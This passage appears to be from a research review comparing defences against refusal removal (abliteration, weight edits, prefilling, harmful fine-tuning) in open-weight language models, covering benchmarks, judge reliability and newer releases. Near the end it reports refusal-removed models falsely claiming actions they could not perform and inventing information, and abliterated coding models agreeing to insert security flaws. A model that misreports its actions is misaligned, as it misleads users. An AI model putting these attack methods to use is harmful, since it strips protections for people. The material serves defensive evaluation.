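ART alone reduced the success of abliteration by 34% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Adding it to TAR, the strongest of the five fine-tuning defences, gave some protection against both, with attack success rates of 43.0% for fine-tuning and 67.0% for abliteration. Kuo and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness to harmful knowledge that the defences leave in the model, where a simple attack can still reach it.

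## Comparisons across defences and across released models

Most teams that propose a defence also design its test, so success rates from different papers are rarely comparable. Brugere and colleagues surveyed earlier tests of defences against abliteration and found that each covered at most one abliteration attack, four rival defences and five models. To compare defences fairly, researchers have to train them all on the same models and attack them in the same ways. If they are comparing released models, they have to put the same effort into editing each one.

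### Seven defences on eight models

In November 2026, Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences, including their own, INSEP, on eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks: difference-in-means ablation, the affine edit, ablation of several directions, an automated search for the best weight edit, and prefilling. Because chance affects both the training of a defence and the attacker's estimate of a direction, they trained every defence three times and ran the first three attacks on each trained model with three different samples of prompts.

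The composite score used to rank the defences combines harmlessness, reply quality and retained MMLU accuracy, and is 1 for a perfect model. Harmful compliance and over-refusal need separate tests because one may not predict the other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between them across 21 models (r = −0.03), though with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. Individual models differed widely. Llama-3 8B complied with 0.3% of harmful requests and refused 11% of harmless ones, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model complied with 30% and refused 0.3%.

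The table gives each defence's composite score, averaged over the eight models. The first column uses the average harm over the five attacks, and the second uses the harm from the most damaging attack on each model. Booster is a defence against harmful fine-tuning. AMRA's scores cover seven models because it could not run on the eighth.

| Defence | Average over attacks | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|
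| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| No defence | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 |

By the first measure, INSEP scored highest on all eight models. Every other defence scored below the undefended model on two to five of them, with ART and LAT at two and ReFAT at five. ReFAT fell below because its average harm was higher than that of the original models (0.586 against 0.499), although its replies were about as coherent. AMRA cut average harm to 0.162 but fell below because it often damaged the model's replies.

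LAT's results depended heavily on the attack. On Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered the harm score from 0.101 to 0.002 under prefilling and from 0.576 to 0.109 under the affine edit. Under the automated weight edit, its score was 0.862, no better than the undefended model's 0.847. If Brugere and colleagues had used only the affine edit and measured only harm, LAT would have ranked first across the eight models, ahead of INSEP. With only the automated edit, it would have ranked fourth.

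The ranking also depends on how the attacks are combined. LAT falls from fourth place to last when only the most damaging attack counts, while AMRA rises from last to third. ReFAT moves from below the undefended model to above it. Someone who has downloaded a model can try every attack and keep the best result, so the second column is closer to the risk for an open-weight model.

### How far the ranking can be trusted

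Brugere and colleagues designed the benchmark, chose the composite score and ranked their own method first, so an independent team should repeat the comparison. Small changes to the formula would not remove INSEP's lead, but some individual rankings depend on the formula. On Mistral 7B, circuit breakers narrowly beat INSEP under the most damaging attack (0.581 against 0.559), although only 62% of replies from the model defended by circuit breakers were coherent. A formula that penalised incoherence more heavily would have put INSEP first.

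The competing defences may also have performed worse than they could have. ReFAT, ART and AMRA had no public code, so Brugere and colleagues reimplemented them from the papers. They tested ART alone, although its inventors proposed it as an addition to other defences. ReFAT performed poorly in this comparison but protected strongly against ablation in Yu and colleagues' own tests. The method may not work as well on other models, or the reimplementation may be missing something.

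To check whether default settings had lowered the competing defences' scores, the researchers trained 100 versions each of five defences on Qwen2.5 7B. The composite score rose from 0.459 to 0.763 for circuit breakers and from 0.416 to 0.743 for AMRA, both still below INSEP's 0.864 with default settings. But the improved circuit-breaker model still had a harm score of 0.824 under ordinary ablation. Its composite was high despite this because the other four attacks almost always failed. If only the most damaging attack counted, the composite would be about 0.16.

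Comparisons also need repeated training runs, because a defence's score can vary between them. AMRA's default composite on Qwen2.5 7B had a standard error of 0.197 over three training runs, compared with 0.016 for INSEP. With only one run, AMRA could have ranked among the best defences or among the worst.

INSEP's score depends on which attacks the attacker can use. In the main benchmark, its worst harm score on Llama-3.2 1B was 0.15. When the attacker could also estimate the refusal direction from other tokens near the end of the prompt, the score rose to 0.33. Training INSEP to cover those tokens lowered it to 0.13. The benchmark also leaves out attackers who optimise a new direction against the defended model's replies.

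### Attackers with more options

Brugere and colleagues left harmful fine-tuning out of the ranking because the defences scored about the same against it. After brief fine-tuning of Llama-3.2 1B, the undefended model had a harm score of 0.727 and the seven defended models scored between 0.705 and 0.790. Four of the seven did worse than the undefended model.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) treated fine-tuning as the main threat. They ran nine attacks, most of them forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tried 40 settings for each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. For every model, the best attack reached a harm score above 0.74 out of 1.

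Five of those models were defended versions of Llama-3 8B, including ones with LAT, ReFAT and circuit breakers. Hossain and colleagues used the weights that the original teams had released, so the failures can't be due to faulty reimplementation. Each result is the maximum over nine attacks, which shows that an attacker with a choice of methods could get past all five defences, but not how well each one resists ablation. The comparison did not include INSEP.

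Defences designed against fine-tuning can fail against attackers who do not fine-tune at all. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo and colleagues report that abliteration and prefilling raised success rates against models with such defences from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The one exception to the starting figure was a model that already complied with 29% of the requests in one benchmark before any attack. The abliteration rates are the share of requests for which at least one of up to 96 versions of the edit worked.

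All these experiments search a limited set of attacks. If two models face the same search and one produces much less harm, that is evidence that it is harder to attack with that amount of effort. A more persistent or inventive attacker might still get more harm out of it than the search did. A high harm score proves that a model is vulnerable, as long as the judge is right, because one successful attack is enough to show this.

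### Whether newer models keep their refusals better

One developer of refusal-removal methods reported that direction-based edits work easily on older models but often fail on the latest ones. Young tested this in November 2026 on five pairs of open models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. He edited every model with three or four direction-based methods and one optimisation-based method, which adjusts the weights without first estimating a refusal direction. He ran a search of the same size for each model and method, and kept the edit that left the fewest refusals while barely changing how replies to harmless prompts began.

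A judge model then measured refusal on 972 harmful prompts not used in the search. The table shows the newer release's refusal rate minus the older one's, in percentage points.

| Pair | Unedited | After direction-based edits (average) | After optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
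| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best. The two unedited models refused about equally often, but after direction-based edits the newer one's refusal rate was 37 points higher. The optimisation-based edit removed most refusals from both, so the newer model's refusals were harder to remove with direction-based edits but not in general. In the Mistral pair, the newer model's refusal rate was 18 points higher before editing and slightly lower afterwards, so whatever made it refuse more did not make its refusals harder to remove.

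Several of these differences could be due to chance in the search. When Young repeated the search for the small Qwen pair, the refusal rate changed significantly in all ten combinations of model and method, by up to 25 points, and the 14-point difference after the optimisation-based edit disappeared. The four larger pairs had only one run each. When Young allowed for variation between runs, using two assumptions about its size, only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits stood out under both.

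Comparisons between models also depend on the choice of prompts. Young combined 772 prompts from public benchmarks with 200 requests for malicious code that he compiled himself. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49 percentage points higher than the older one's on the code requests, but 7 points lower on the public prompts. Its overall rate was 5 points higher, but a study with a different mix of prompts could have found it lower.

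The pairs also differ in size, architecture and training data, so release date alone may not explain any of the changes. For example, the Gemma and OLMo models rescale each layer's output after the point where the edit acts, which lets part of the deleted direction return. When Young corrected one of the direction-based methods for this, refusal fell in all four models, but the newer OLMo model's refusal rate was still 57 points higher than the older one's.

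An auditor who relies on a limited search for edits can overestimate how much refusal survives in practice. The best of Young's own edits left Qwen3.8 27B refusing 14.0% of the harmful prompts, while a version someone else had already published refused 1.4%. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figures were 10.8% and 0.7%. The public versions' average scores on general tests were within about one point of the original models' scores, so they had lost little general ability.

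### When judges disagree about edited models

Editing a model can make its replies harder to classify. Young measured how well phrase matching agreed with the judge model on the same replies, using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.73 for the original models and 0.39 for the edited ones. Edited models often answered and then added a warning, which phrase matching counted as a refusal if the text it checked included the warning. When applied to the whole reply, phrase matching gave a refusal rate 8 points higher than the judge model did.

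When phrase matching covered only the beginning of each reply, the two methods agreed almost exactly on average, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For a single model they typically differed by 7 points, which is more than the whole measured effect in some of the pairs. A second judge model agreed much better with the first (0.82), but two judges can make the same mistakes, and Young had no human labels to check them against.

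Brugere and colleagues checked replies by hand and found that whether phrase matching or a judge model is more accurate depends on the defence. With ART, phrase matching was wrong in nearly all the disagreements, because it missed the defended model's usual evasion. With INSEP, the two methods disagreed on 54 of about 500 replies, and the judge was wrong in 41 of these cases, mostly because it labelled harmful answers as refusals. In one of these cases, the model briefly warned about the consequences of stealing a neighbour's Christmas decorations, then gave instructions for doing it.

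A judge that mislabels such replies makes INSEP look safer, while phrase matching makes ART look less safe. Brugere and colleagues measured harm with a separate classifier, so these errors do not affect the harm scores in their ranking, but they would affect a ranking based on refusal rate alone.

Judges can also affect which attack the experimenter reports. Young's search chose its edits by phrase matching on 100 development prompts. The method that scored best on those prompts was also best on the held-out prompts in only 7 of 12 comparisons. For the optimisation-based edit, the difference between older and newer releases had opposite signs on the development and held-out prompts in three of the four larger pairs.

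Young recommends that audits use at least two kinds of edit, two runs of each, prompts from several sources and two judges, and report results for more than one limit on how far the edit may change the model. He also suggests that people label a sample of the replies on which the judges disagree. Labelling about 100 such replies per pair would be enough to estimate an error rate near 10% to within about 6 points.

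### Compliance is not competence

A model that stops refusing does not necessarily give useful help. In Young's four larger pairs, a classifier rated 75% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful. The other quarter may have been harmless, though counting refusals alone would class them as successful attacks. The length limit also cut off about two thirds of the non-refusals across all five pairs, so the study could not establish whether the complete answers would have worked.

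Some methods of removing refusal teach a model to accept any request, including impossible ones. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) studied models whose refusals had been removed by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired replies. These models responded as if they had complied even when they could not. One reported carrying out an action outside the conversation that it had no means of performing. When asked about things that do not exist, the models almost always made up information. After brief further training, their replies acknowledged their limits again, and they remained largely as compliant with harmful requests as before. Abliterated models behaved more like the originals, although this varied between models.

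Tests of skill show the same gap between willingness and ability to help. Young cites an experiment in which removing a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Hossain and colleagues found that an attack can also reduce ability. Without a limit on lost accuracy, their search sometimes selected models that scored as very harmful but had lost much of the ability needed to cause real harm.

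High compliance is still a concern, because a model may already be able to do what it agrees to do. In another study that Young cites, abliterated coding models agreed to insert security flaws into software, but their success rate depended on their size. The same compliance rate is therefore more dangerous in a more capable model, and rates measured on models with a few billion parameters are a poor guide to how much harm a much larger model could do after the same edit.
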